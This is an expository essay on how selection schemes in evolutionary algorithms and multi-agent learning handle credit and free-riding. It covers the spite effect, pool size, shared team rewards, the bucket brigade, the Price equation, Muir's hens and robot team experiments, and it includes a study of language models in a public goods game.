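Arifovic and Maschek disputed this contrast in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model* (2006). Arifovic had reported in 1994 that both kinds of learning led to the competitive outcome. She and Maschek questioned Vriend's result because it might depend on his particular genetic algorithm and on the costs he gave the firms.

Vallee and Yildizoglu trace the disagreement to how firms evaluate strategies they did not use in the last period. In Arifovic's models, a firm estimates what each of its strategies would have earned at that period's price. Suppose both firms in the two-firm market produce 4 and the margin is 4. Each firm expects to earn 20 from an output of 5 and 24 from an output of 6. It would actually earn 15 and 12, because its own extra output lowers the price. It keeps expanding as long as the margin is positive, which leads to the competitive outcome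 without any comparison between firms. Competitive output in a simulation therefore does not by itself show that the spite effect caused it.

To test this, Vallee and Yildizoglu simulated 20 firms whose unit costs rise with output, and gave each firm 20 strategies. In this market, the Nash price is 82.1 and the competitive price is 74.2. Output differs by less than 5 per cent between the two equilibria, but a firm's profit is about 151 at the Nash price and about 83 at the competitive price. When firms used estimated profits, the price quickly fell to the competitive level. When they used the profits they had actually earned, the price could settle at the Nash level, but only if the strategies were played against one another often enough between updates.

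With an update after every round, firms had trouble finding the Nash price, because a firm can learn little from one round about how its own output affects the price. They did much better with 50 or 100 rounds between updates, as long as they chose which strategy to play with some randomness. Firms that always played their best-looking strategy tended to cut output too far. The authors also quote Carlos Alós-Ferrer, who explains that a firm that remembers its past profits will find that the Nash output earned the most, and will return to it after a mistake.

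These simulations support Vriend's account, but the test was narrow because all the starting strategies lay between 1 per cent below the Nash output and 1 per cent above the competitive output. The results show which equilibrium firms choose when they start close to both, but provide much less evidence about whether firms would find either one if they started further away.

### Whether settings can overcome the effect

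Alkemade, La Poutré and Amman argued that social learning doesn't have to end in the competitive outcome. In *Robust Evolutionary Algorithm Design for Socio-economic Simulation* (2006), they argued that researchers should choose a genetic algorithm's settings separately from those of the economic model. Researchers commonly take the settings directly from the model, so a market with only a few firms may get a genetic algorithm with only a few strategies, which they argued hinders learning. An earlier paper, *On social learning and robust evolutionary algorithm design in economic games* (2005), reports that social learning reached the Nash outcome when the settings were chosen separately, with higher profits than in the competitive outcome.

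Alkemade, La Poutré and Amman (2008) corrected their evidence for this after finding an error in the part of their program that mutates strategies. They say that their main conclusions still hold, including the claim that social learning can overcome the spite effect, but that some individual runs converge quite differently from the published ones. Waltman and van Eck (2008), in a comment on the correction, focus on premature convergence, in which a population loses its variety before it has found a good strategy. The original papers reported extreme premature convergence when the settings came from the economic model, but the corrected figure is much lower, which weakens the case against the common practice.

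The claim is compatible with Schaffer's result, which applies when the firms in one market make up the whole selection pool. If the program holds many more strategies than a market has firms, most of the pool is outside the market where the harm occurs.

### Larger pools weaken the effect

Suppose a program pairs N firms at random in separate two-firm markets, then compares all N profits. Every firm produces 4 units except one, which produces 5. That firm earns 15, its direct rival earns 12 and all the others earn 16. If N is 4, the other three firms average 14.67, so the firm producing 5 earns more than their average. If N is 6, the other five average 15.2, so it earns less.

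A smaller move can still succeed in the pool of 6. If outputs can take any value, the output from which no single firm can improve its relative payoff is

q = 12(N − 1)/(3N − 4).

| Firms in the selection pool | Stable output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.50 | 13.50 |
| 6 | 4.29 | 14.69 |
| 100 | 4.01 | 15.95 |

Going from one market to two removes most of the damage, and with 100 firms the result is almost the Nash equilibrium.

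This calculation compares each firm with the average of the others, which suits proportionate selection, but other selection methods can give a different result. In the pool of 4, the firm that moved to 5 has an expected 1.02 copies under proportionate selection, so its output spreads slightly. Under rank selection it has an expected 0.8 copies, because two of the other three firms rank above it and the size of its direct rival's loss makes no difference.

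Selection across many markets can even lead to restraint. Dixon, Wallis and Moss (2002) applied the replicator equation to pairs of firms that each set their output based on the other's past output. They found strong pressure towards collusion, as long as there was little noise. Because these firms could respond to each other, as Tit for Tat does, we can't attribute the result to the comparison across markets alone.

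### Spite in a very large population

The size of the selection pool matters here, and it can be much smaller than the population. Morgan and Steiglitz show this with a change to the replicator equation. In their model, two individuals from an infinite population meet, and one may then adopt the other's type. If they decide by comparing the average payoffs of their types across the population, the standard equation follows. If they compare only what each earned in that one encounter, the share x<sub>i</sub> of type *i* changes at the rate

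x<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>j</sub> (a<sub>ij</sub> − a<sub>ji</sub>),

where a<sub>ij</sub> is the payoff of type *i* when it meets type *j*. The opponent's payoff now counts as much as the agent's own, with a minus sign. For cases in between, Morgan and Steiglitz use the standard equation but replace each payoff a<sub>ij</sub> with a<sub>ij</sub> − αa<sub>ji</sub>. The parameter α runs from 0, which gives the standard equation, to 1, where only the single encounter counts.

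In the Hawk-Dove game, a Hawk that meets a Dove earns 2 points and the Dove earns nothing, so when α is 1 the Hawk's type always gains from the encounter. Two Hawks injure each other equally, so neither gains an advantage. Hawks therefore spread until no Doves are left. Everyone then averages −1 per contest, whereas a population of Doves would average 1. Under the standard equation, Hawks stop spreading when they make up half the population, because beyond that point the average Hawk earns less than the average Dove.

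Morgan and Steiglitz checked their equation in simulations with 1,000 individuals and a milder version of the game, in which the resource was worth 0.4 and an injury cost 0.6. The number of Hawks settled at 667 with α = 0 and at 815 with α = 0.1. With α = 0.2 or more, all 1,000 became Hawks. These figures match the equation, and the number of Hawks at the start made no difference. Morgan and Steiglitz expect α to be small in nature, where an animal's survival rarely depends on a single opponent, but in a computer program the programmer chooses its value. A tournament between two agents that have just played each other corresponds to α = 1, however many other agents the program contains.

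There is also a formula that connects α to pool size. Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, restates a result that Hilbe proved in 2011 for an infinite population whose members play and reproduce in random groups of N. The replicator equation still applies if we replace each payoff a<sub>ij</sub> with

a<sub>ij</sub> − (a<sub>ij</sub> + a<sub>ji</sub>)/N.

Apart from a constant factor, this is a<sub>ij</sub> − a<sub>ji</sub>/(N − 1), so α equals 1/(N − 1) and selection in a pool of N puts a weight of −1/(N − 1) on the opponent's payoff. The stable outputs in the table of firms follow from the same weight. With the original Hawk-Dove payoffs, Hawks take over completely in pools of four or fewer. They make up 83 per cent of the population in pools of five and 51 per cent in pools of a hundred.

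### The pool size that a public good needs

We can use the same reasoning to find when selection favours contributing to a public good. Suppose a program repeatedly draws random groups of n players from a pool of N, then compares all N players' average scores over many draws. In each group, each player can contribute 1 unit. The program multiplies the group's total contribution by m and divides the result equally among its members.

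A player who contributes pays 1 and gets back m/n, so its own score changes by m/n − 1. Each of its n − 1 partners also gains m/n. Averaged over the N − 1 other agents in the pool, that is a gain of (m/n)(n − 1)/(N − 1). Contributing improves the player's relative payoff if its own gain is larger than this average, which works out as

m > n(N − 1)/(N − n).

The number of players who already contribute makes no difference to this condition. For groups of four, the required multiplier is as follows.

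| Players in the selection pool | Multiplier needed for contributing to spread |
|---|---|
| 4 | none is large enough |
| 8 | 7 |
| 16 | 5 |
| 100 | about 4.1 |
| unlimited | 4 |

When the group is the whole pool, the denominator is zero and no multiplier is enough. Everyone receives the same share of the pot, so a contributor always ends up 1 unit behind a free-rider. In an unlimited pool, the multiplier only has to exceed 4, which is also the point at which a contributor gets back more than it put in. The original example's multiplier of 2 is below every value in the table.

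The spite effect is clearest with a multiplier of 5. Each contributed unit returns 1.25 to every member of the group, including the contributor, so a player who keeps its unit loses 0.25 and makes each of its three partners lose 1.25. In a pool of 8, the other seven agents lose 0.54 on average, so selection favours the player who kept its unit. In a pool of 20, the others lose only 0.20 on average, so selection favours contributors. In a pool of 16, the player's loss equals the average loss of the others. In smaller pools, selection works against contributing, even though it benefits the contributor and all its partners.

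We can also describe this in terms of assortment. An agent cannot be its own partner, so in a pool of N agents, a contributor is less likely than a free-rider to meet other contributors. The difference in probability is 1/(N − 1), so random grouping produces a small negative assortment that disappears only as the pool becomes very large.

### Five language models in pools of 6 and 30

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a game between language models. The study tested five models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. An equal split of the target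 is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

The paper proves that, for any two players in the same game, the difference in expected payoff depends only on their own contributions. If player *i* contributes x<sub>i</sub> in total and player *j* contributes x<sub>j</sub>, player *i* is ahead by

c(x<sub>j</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>),

where c is 1 if the group reached the target and 1 − p if it did not. Unless the catastrophe is certain, whoever contributes less does better than the others in the group, whether or not the group succeeds.

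Among the five models, Qwen3-235B tended to contribute least relative to the others in its group. It typically paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Suppose it does this in a group with five players who each pay 20. The pot reaches 118, which is 2 units short of the target. At p = 0.9, Qwen3-235B has an expected payoff of 2.2 units and the others have 2 each. If it had paid the last 2 units, all six would have kept 20. Withholding them lowers its own expected payoff by 17.8 units and each other player's by 18, so it ranks first in the group.

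To find out which model would be favoured by selection, Huynh and colleagues ran 1,500 games in which two models shared the six seats in every possible proportion. They then used the average payoffs to calculate what would happen in a population where agents copy one another. A randomly chosen agent compares its payoff with another's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to switch to the other agent's model. New models enter rarely, so the population nearly always consists of a single model. The calculation gives the share of time that each model makes up the whole population.

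With a population of six, the whole selection pool plays in one game, and Qwen3-235B came first. At p = 0.9, populations weighted by selection reached the target in only 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for a model picked at random from the five. With a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. That model paid exactly 20 units in nearly every game it played against copies of itself. At p = 0.1, Qwen3-235B came first at both population sizes.

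The winner changed at only seven or eight agents, and the example suggests why. In a pool of seven, each game leaves one agent out, so a player who pays 20 avoids Qwen3-235B in one of every six games it plays. It keeps 20 units in that game and expects 2 in each of the other five, for an average of 5. Qwen3-235B is in every game it plays, so it still averages 2.2. At p = 0.1, failure costs much less. Qwen3-235B then averages 19.8, and players who pay 20 average 19.7 even in a pool of 30, which is consistent with its lead at low risk. This arithmetic assumes that every model plays exactly the same way every time, but in the actual games, five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with one of Qwen3-235B still reached the target 11 times out of 30.

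Huynh and colleagues measured the payoffs in real games but calculated the selection process, so no population of models evolved. The winners stayed the same when the researchers resampled the games, made selection stronger or enlarged the population further, but some changed under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the five models. Changing the population from 6 to 30 also changes how much chance affects which model takes over, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection pool. The researchers ran only ten games at each risk level for each way of dividing the six seats between two models, all with the same prompt.

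## Why a reward shared by everyone teaches nothing

Free-riders spread when a program copies agents according to their own scores. If the four players in the public goods game are the whole selection pool, rewarding every player for the group's success as well slows that spread but can't make contributors spread instead. With the shared reward, each player's score depends partly on the group's total, so a player who keeps its unit loses some of that reward.

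### Mixing each score with the pool average

Suppose the program replaces each agent's score s<sub>i</sub> with a mixture of that score and the pool's average score s̄:

(1 − w)s<sub>i</sub> + w s̄.

With w = 0, every agent keeps its own score, and with w = 1, everyone gets the average. Mixing leaves the average itself unchanged, so an agent's distance from it becomes

(1 − w)s<sub>i</sub> + w s̄ − s̄ = (1 − w)(s<sub>i</sub> − s̄).

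Every gap shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking does not change for any w below 1. The table shows this for the round with three contributors, where the average is 1.75. The last two columns give expected copies under proportionate selection.

| Weight w | Contributor's mixed score | Free-rider's mixed score | Contributor's fitness | Free-rider's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.500 | 2.500 | 0.857 | 1.429 |
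| 0.5 | 1.625 | 2.125 | 0.929 | 1.214 |
| 0.8 | 1.700 | 1.900 | 0.971 | 1.086 |
| 1 | 1.750 | 1.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Under rank, truncation-uniform and tournament selection, which use only the order of the scores, even w = 0.99 has no effect.

At w = 1, each of the four players leaves one copy on average, and chance decides who leaves more. If the program fills each place independently, each player has a 32 per cent chance of leaving no copies. Without mutation, the whole population eventually descends from one of the original four players, and there is a one in four chance that this ancestor is the free-rider.

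The mixed reward does contain useful information for an agent that can compare its own results across rounds. If the free-rider contributes in the next round, its own score falls from 2.5 to 2, but the average rises from 1.75 to 2. With w = 0.8, its mixed score therefore rises from 1.9 to 2. In general, contributing changes a player's mixed score by

−0.5(1 − w) + 0.25w,

which is positive once w exceeds two thirds. An agent that learned from its own mixed rewards would then have a reason to contribute. A selection step compares the free-rider's 1.9 with the 1.7 of the other three players in the same round, and so it still favours the free-rider.

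### A reward shared within one of many teams

A reward shared by a team can guide selection if the pool contains other teams to compare it with. Suppose two teams of four play the public goods game, one with three contributors and the other with one. Their totals are 7 and 5. If each player's score is the team's average, members of the first team get 1.75 and members of the second get 1.25. Under proportionate selection with eight places, each member of the first team gets 1.167 copies on average, and each member of the second gets 0.833.

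The four contributors in the pool then together get 4.33 copies on average, compared with 3.33 if each player had kept its own score. Contributors gain because more of them are in the better team. But the free-rider in that team also gets 1.167 copies on average, while the lone contributor in the other team gets 0.833. The program copies the free-rider along with the teammates who produced its score. If both teams had two contributors, their scores would tie and selection would again be random.

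A team's score says less about each member as the team grows. Let the score be the sum of n independent contributions, each with variance σ<sup>2</sup>. One member's contribution has covariance σ<sup>2</sup> with the total, whose standard deviation is σ√n, so the correlation between them is

σ<sup>2</sup> / (σ × σ√n) = 1/√n.

The correlation between a member's contribution and the team's total is 0.5 for 4 members and 0.1 for 100. If contributions follow a normal distribution, a member who contributes more than average is in an above-average team 67 per cent of the time when teams have 4 members, but only 53 per cent when they have 100.

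Repeated play with new teammates can recover the signal. Suppose each agent always contributes the same amount, and the program averages its team's score over T rounds with different random partners. The correlation between an agent's contribution and this average is

1/√(1 + (n − 1)/T).

A team of 100 needs 33 rounds to reach the correlation of 0.5 that a team of 4 reaches after one round. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to n − 1, where n is the team size.

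Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related limit for agents that learn to cooperate by trial and error. In the worst case, algorithms that rely only on a global reward need a number of examples that grows roughly linearly with the number of agents. The paper also describes algorithms that use local rewards, for which the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically.

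The 1/√n rule assumes that teammates' contributions vary independently. In a team of 100, one member's contribution then has a correlation of 0.1 with the total. If each pair of contributions has a correlation of 0.25, that figure rises to 0.51, and in a team of identical copies it is 1. This higher correlation is one reason to select whole teams of related agents.

### Learning from a shared reward over many attempts

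Agents that learn by policy gradient can also use a shared reward. Policy gradient tries many variations of the same agent's behaviour and makes actions more likely when a high reward follows them. An agent rewarded for a teammate's good move will sometimes reinforce a useless action of its own, but over many attempts these errors cancel out and the useful actions become more likely.

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of four small language models. In one task, each agent received a private number, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted all four numbers in order. After training with a shared reward, teams solved 93 per cent of new problems. When each agent was rewarded only for submitting a correct list itself, teams solved 13 per cent. Sending a number then helped only an agent's teammates, so agents learned to wait for the others' numbers, and many eventually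 sent nothing.

The shared reward worked because the program compared teams with each other. For each problem, it ran eight independent attempts. It calculated each team's advantage by subtracting the average of the eight rewards from the team's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the eight. Every member of a team learned from the same advantage. If the program had instead subtracted the average reward within each team, every advantage would have been zero.

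All the agents in these teams were copies of one model, and every update went into that model, so a free-riding type of agent could not leave more copies than its teammates. Jha and colleagues trained each condition only once. In a second task, agents searched a maze, and any one of them could reach the exit alone. Individual rewards did about as well there as the shared reward.

When agents learn from a shared reward, the noise in their updates increases with team size. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a policy-gradient variance that grows approximately linearly with the number of agents. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) proves, under its assumptions, that the information the team reward carries about one agent's actions falls to zero as the team grows. It uses this result to explain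 how a population split into smaller teams can outperform one fully cooperative group.

In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) measured this noise in teams of language models that answered school mathematics problems. Each agent proposed an answer, and a router picked one for grading. A shared reward pushes each agent in the right direction on average, but each update also includes the luck of all the other agents. They compared it with a kind of difference reward, which subtracts an estimate of what the team would have earned without the agent. Before training, this difference reward had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine.

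In training with nine agents, the copy that learned from the alternative signal beat the copy that learned from the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. With three agents, none of the less noisy signals tested improved on the shared reward. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) also found that replacing individual rewards with a team reward in the video game Space Invaders had no large effect on MAPPO, an algorithm designed for training several agents together. That comparison used only one run with each kind of reward. So a shared reward can be good enough for a small team, but its noise does more harm as the team grows.

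### The bucket brigade

The same problem arises inside a single agent if its parts compete for credit. In the 1970s, John Holland began work on learning classifier systems, in which many if-then rules together control one agent. Each rule, or classifier, responds to messages from the environment or from other rules, and a genetic algorithm breeds new rules from successful ones. But a rule may help only by setting up another rule that acts several steps later, so the program needs a way to pass credit back to the earlier rule.

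*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes a way to assign credit through a small economy of rules. Each rule has a strength, which works like a cash balance. When messages match a rule's conditions, the rule bids a fraction of its strength, and the highest bidders act. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules whose messages it used, split equally in the simplest version. When the environment pays out, all the rules active then share the payment equally. The next time the sequence runs, those rules have more strength and pay more to the rules before them. Credit moves back one step with each repetition, and the program doesn't have to remember the whole sequence.

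Holland considered a parasite, a rule that would collect payments without doing anything useful. It sends the message that a later rule needs but doesn't put the environment into the state that rule needs to act. The later rule often stays inactive, so the parasite pays its bid and gets nothing back, and eventually it becomes too weak to compete. Holland set aside what he called a more interesting case, in which the parasite acts at the same moment as a rule that does the work.

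The equal split makes that case look like the public goods game. Suppose a useful rule bids a tenth of its strength and receives 10 points each time it acts. Its strength settles at 100, where its bid equals its income. If a parasite with the same bidding fraction always acts alongside it, each receives 5 points and both settle at 50. Their equal strengths give the program no basis for breeding from one rather than the other.

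A rule can also receive credit for an outcome that it makes worse. In *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, Grefenstette (1988) tested an example in which one rule earned 1,000 points in one position and nothing in another. A second rule always led to the bad position. The bucket brigade still passed credit to this second rule from the first, whose strength included what it earned in the good position. After 1,000 episodes, the second rule had a strength of 644, while a competitor that led to a reward of 300 had a strength of 300.

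Grefenstette compared this with a profit-sharing plan. At the end of an episode, each rule that acted in it gives up a fraction of its strength and receives the same fraction of the final reward. A rule's strength then approaches the average final reward of the episodes in which it acts. The rule that led to the bad position ended with a strength of 4. All the rules in an episode get the same reward, but different rules act in different episodes, so their averages differ. Profit sharing can't distinguish between two rules that always act together.

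Westerdale (2024), in *Learning Resembles Evolution even when using Temporal Difference*, calls rules that take payoff produced by others "freeloaders". He treats the bucket brigade as a special case of temporal-difference learning, which updates each estimate of future reward using the next estimate instead of waiting for the final result. The bucket brigade converges to the correct values if each state has its own rule, but when one rule covers several states, its strength blends good situations with bad ones. The average payoff across those states stays the same, so undeserved credit for one state reduces the credit for another. Westerdale concludes that freeloaders can lower the system's average payoff and that they generally persist, although there are ways to combat them.

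### Scoring single rules or whole rule sets

The difficulty of passing credit between rules helped split the field. *The Credit Assignment Problem* (Demski, 2019) describes how Kenneth De Jong and Smith founded the "Pittsburgh" approach, while Holland's original approach became known as "Michigan". A Michigan system scores and copies single rules. A Pittsburgh system scores complete rule sets, so the rules in a set succeed or fail together. Demski compares Michigan to a company that promotes its best employees, and Pittsburgh to customers who choose between companies.

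In a Michigan system, the rules must work together to solve the task but also compete for places in the population. The Pittsburgh approach removes this conflict within a set, but it also copies useless rules that belong to good sets. Smith's system, LS-1, separates useful rules from useless ones only indirectly, through crossover. When two sets exchange parts, each rule is combined with different rules, and over time the number of copies of a group of rules depends on the average performance of the sets that contain it. Grefenstette notes that LS-1 cannot directly use information about how well a single rule performs.

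He compared both approaches on a task with eight decisions and a final reward of up to 1,000 points. His own system, RUDI, selected whole rule sets but also used both measures of rule strength. Profit-sharing strength influenced which rule acted, and bucket-brigade strength helped crossover keep together rules that acted in sequence.

| System | What selection copies | Credit for single rules | Average final reward |
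|---|---|---|---|
| RUDI | Rule sets | Profit sharing and bucket brigade | 943 |
| LS-1.5 | Rule sets | Profit sharing | 791 |
| LS-1.0 | Rule sets | None | 724 |
| Profit sharing | Single rules | Profit sharing | 632 |
| Bucket brigade | Single rules | Bucket brigade | 468 |
| Random choice | Nothing | None | 250 |

Selecting rule sets did better than selecting single rules, and RUDI, which added credit for single rules, did better still. These results are averages over five runs, and Grefenstette warns that the single-rule systems' results depend on many settings that researchers had little experience in choosing. Still, RUDI's lead is a reason to doubt that a designer must choose between rule sets and single rules.

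According to Demski, two later methods made the debate obsolete. Backpropagation, which calculates how each weight in a neural network affects the error, passes credit back along chains correctly. Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that estimates the future reward of each action, assigns credit while an agent is still acting. Bull's *On using ZCS in a Simulated Continuous Double-Auction Market* describes the credit scheme of ZCS, a later classifier system, as very similar to Q-learning. Westerdale's analysis suggests that freeloaders remained a problem, because he expects them in nearly every system that estimates values by temporal differences.

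### Who decides what evolution should favour

Demski defines credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback into improvements to a strategy. He argues that this is easier for a system that predicts than for one that acts. A predictor can move its prediction towards what it observes. An agent sees only the result of the action it took, so it doesn't know what another action would have achieved. It also may not know which earlier actions caused the result. Demski calls this the gradient gap, and argues that agents close it by learning to predict how well things will go and using those predictions to judge their actions.

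Biological evolution is his exception, because each genome's reproductive success is itself the feedback that changes the population. He argues that artificial evolution can't work this way, because somebody must decide what to reproduce and what to kill off, as animal breeders do. He presents the whole argument as intuitive and conjectural.

The argument clearly holds for the programs described so far, because their designers chose how scores turn into copies. But choosing a measure of success is often easier than dividing the credit for it. Demski accepts that a designer has something to optimise when they can run a complete system through its task and score the result, as with the robot in Mitchell's example. The designer of the public goods game can likewise say that a total of 8 is best, but this doesn't determine how to divide credit for a total of 7 among four players.

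Demski also suggests that one can't tell which parts of a complex system deserve credit without a model of how it works. He acknowledges that policy gradients are a partial counterexample. They credit a reward to every action that came before it and rely on repetition to cancel the mistakes, but he argues that this requires the same situations to recur many times. Jha and colleagues trained their teams in this way. Eight attempts at each problem provided the repetition, and the teams learned to share their numbers without any estimate of each member's contribution.

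The feedback that natural evolution provides without a designer is also of limited use, because it favours whatever reproduces most. Some artificial life simulations work similarly, with no program to rank the agents. An agent reproduces once it has gathered enough energy, and the designer decides only how agents can obtain energy and what they use it for. If the units in the public goods game were energy, the free-rider would reproduce first.

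## Selecting teams instead of individuals

Copying whole teams instead of individuals removes a free-rider's advantage over its teammates, because every member of a team then leaves the same number of copies. Teams with more contributors have higher total scores, so they leave more copies. Biologists call this group selection and have a standard equation for measuring it.

### The Price equation

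George Price published the equation in 1970 and extended it to groups in 1972. Let x<sub>i</sub> be 1 if agent *i* contributes and 0 if it doesn't, let w<sub>i</sub> be its fitness, and let p be the contributors' share of the population. If copies are exact and fitness averages 1, selection changes p by

Δp = Cov(w<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>).

This covariance is positive if contributors leave more copies on average than free-riders, and negative if they leave fewer. Price's full equation has another term for differences between originals and copies, such as mutations. If the agents belong to teams of equal size, the covariance splits into two parts:

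Δp = Cov(W<sub>g</sub>, X<sub>g</sub>) + average over teams of Cov<sub>g</sub>(w<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>).

Here W<sub>g</sub> is the average fitness in team *g* and X<sub>g</sub> is the fraction of its members who contribute. The between-team part, Cov(W<sub>g</sub>, X<sub>g</sub>), is positive if teams with a larger fraction of contributors tend to leave more copies per member. The within-team part is negative if free-riders leave more copies than their contributing teammates.

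The previous section described two teams of four, one with three contributors and one with a single contributor. Under proportionate selection with eight places, each agent's fitness is two thirds of its score.

| | Team with three contributors | Team with one contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 7 | 5 |
| Contributor's fitness, individual selection | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| Free-rider's fitness, individual selection | 1.667 | 1.000 |
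| Every member's fitness, team selection | 1.167 | 0.833 |

The better team's average fitness is 0.167 above 1, and its share of contributors is 0.25 above one half. The other team is below 1 and one half by the same amounts, so the between-team covariance is 0.167 × 0.25 = 0.042. Within each team, free-riders have higher fitness than contributors, which gives a covariance of −0.125. Under individual selection, the two covariances add up to −0.083, so contributors fall from 50 to 41.7 per cent of the population. Team selection keeps only the between-team covariance, so contributors rise to 54.2 per cent.

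A positive between-team part doesn't prove that teammates help one another. Suppose contributing simply gave an agent 1 extra point and did nothing for anyone else. The two teams would still score 7 and 5, and the between-team part would still be 0.042, only because one team happened to have more of the better agents. Biologists therefore also use contextual analysis, which estimates how an agent's score depends on its own behaviour and on its team's average. In the public goods game the score is

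1 − x<sub>i</sub> + 2X<sub>g</sub>,

so the team's average matters. In the private version the score is 1 + x<sub>i</sub>, and the team's average has no effect.

### How much the make-up of teams matters

Let R be the fraction of the variation in contributing that lies between teams. It is 1 if every team consists entirely of contributors or entirely of free-riders, and 0 if all teams have the same mix. From the formula for the score, the between-team part is proportional to R and the within-team part to −(1 − R). The change in the contributors' share is therefore

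(2R − 1) p(1 − p)/(1 + p) under individual selection, and

R p(1 − p)/(1 + p) under team selection.

The table gives both for a population that is half contributors.

| R | Individual selection | Team selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.083 | +0.042 |
| 0.50 | 0 | +0.083 |
| 0.75 | +0.083 | +0.125 |
| 1.00 | +0.167 | +0.167 |

The two example teams have an R of 0.25, which is also the average for teams of four drawn at random from a very large population. Random teams of 100 have an R of 0.01, and team selection then adds less than 0.2 percentage points per generation, because a large team's score depends little on any one member. Filling each team with copies of a single agent raises R to 1. Contributors then spread equally fast under both methods, because a free-rider has no contributors on its team to exploit.

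Some models apply both kinds of selection at once. *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Cooney, 2018) studies groups whose members compete on individual payoff while the groups compete on average payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors gain inside each group, but groups with some cooperators beat groups of defectors. In the public goods game with random teams of four, one step of individual selection undoes about two steps of team selection.

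### What happens after the first round of copying

If the program copies whole teams, it has only two places to fill, and the better team fills each with probability 7/12. The better team fills both places 34 per cent of the time, the other team fills both 17 per cent of the time, and each team fills one 49 per cent of the time.

So about half the time, the next generation consists of two identical teams. Their scores tie, so the between-team part is zero and team selection has no effect. If both are copies of the better team, each still has its free-rider. Only mutation or reshuffling the members can create a team of four contributors.

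Reshuffling teams would be risky under individual selection, because it gives free-riders new contributors to exploit. It does less harm under team selection, since a free-rider is never copied more than its current teammates. Reshuffling also restores differences between teams, but it splits up members who may have worked well together.

### Muir's hens

Animal breeders faced the same problem with hens. A hen in a shared cage may lay more eggs by keeping its cage-mates from the food or injuring them, so breeding from the best individual layers can produce aggressive birds. Starting in 1982, William Muir housed hens with the same father together, one family per cage, and kept or rejected each family as a group.

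Muir (1996), in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages*, reported that annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the fourth. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mostly because hens lived longer. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, while the laying rate of living hens rose less, from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 days.

Hens from an unselected control line, housed one to a cage, had a mortality of 9.1 per cent, so the selected hens survived about as well in shared cages as unselected hens did alone. No unselected hens were kept in shared cages over the same years, so we can't be sure that selection caused the whole fall in mortality. The cages also held relatives, which raises R, so we can't tell how much team selection and relatedness each contributed.

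### Robots in uniform and mixed teams

*Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) reports an experiment that varied the genetic makeup of teams separately from whether selection acted on individuals or teams. The experiment evolved simulated teams of ten small wheeled robots that pushed tokens to a white wall. One robot could push a small token, but moving a large one took at least two robots. A string of 256 bits encoded the 32 connection weights of each robot's neural network.

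All ten robots in a uniform team had the same string, while each robot in a mixed team had its own. The program selected parents in proportion to either their own points or their team's total, which gave four combinations of team type and selection method. For mixed teams under team selection, it chose two teams, drew a random member from each and bred from that pair, so it did not copy teams whole.

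There were three tasks:

- With only small tokens in the arena, each token paid 1 point to the robot that delivered it, and no cooperation was necessary.
- With four large tokens, each token paid 1 point to all ten members of the team, whether or not they had helped.
- With six small tokens and four large ones, the same payments applied, so a robot could collect small tokens for itself while its teammates delivered the large ones for everyone.

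Each population had 100 teams and evolved for 300 generations. Every combination of task, team type and selection method had 20 independent runs. The researchers then tested the best final team from each run 1,000 times and compared the team scores.

| Task | Uniform teams, either method | Mixed teams, individual selection | Mixed teams, team selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tokens | Second | Best | Worst |
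| Large tokens | Best | Worse | Worse |
| Both | Best | Worse, favouring small tokens | Worse, favouring large tokens |

For uniform teams, the selection method made no significant difference in any task, as expected from the table of R values. Waibel and colleagues point out that this follows from proportionate selection, under which a team's chance of supplying a parent equals the sum of its members' chances. Truncation could favour strings that sometimes produce one very high individual score but a lower average, but they found no difference when they tried it with the best 30 per cent.

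Mixed teams won on the small-token task because their search was larger. A population of 1,000 robots contains 1,000 different strings in mixed teams but only 100 in uniform teams. When the researchers gave both kinds of team the same number of strings and the same number of tests per string, the advantage disappeared. Mixed teams under team selection still did worst, because a string could be better or worse than its team.

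When all the tokens were large, the best uniform teams scored up to 70 per cent higher than the best mixed ones. Mixed teams did equally badly under both selection methods, because the shared reward gave every member of a team the same score. They still scored lower than uniform teams when the researchers equalised the search. The researchers then gave 5 points to each of the two robots that pushed a large token, instead of 1 point to all ten. With this change, individual selection beat team selection in mixed teams, but uniform teams still scored higher, possibly because a robot in a uniform team has to coordinate with only one type of partner, while a robot in a mixed team has nine different partners, who change every generation.

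In the task with both kinds of token, individual selection in mixed teams produced robots that neglected the large tokens. The spite effect can explain little of this, because with 1,000 robots in the pool, a point for each of nine teammates raises the average of the other 999 by only 0.009. The larger problem was free-riding, because a robot received its point for a large token even if it spent its time on small ones.

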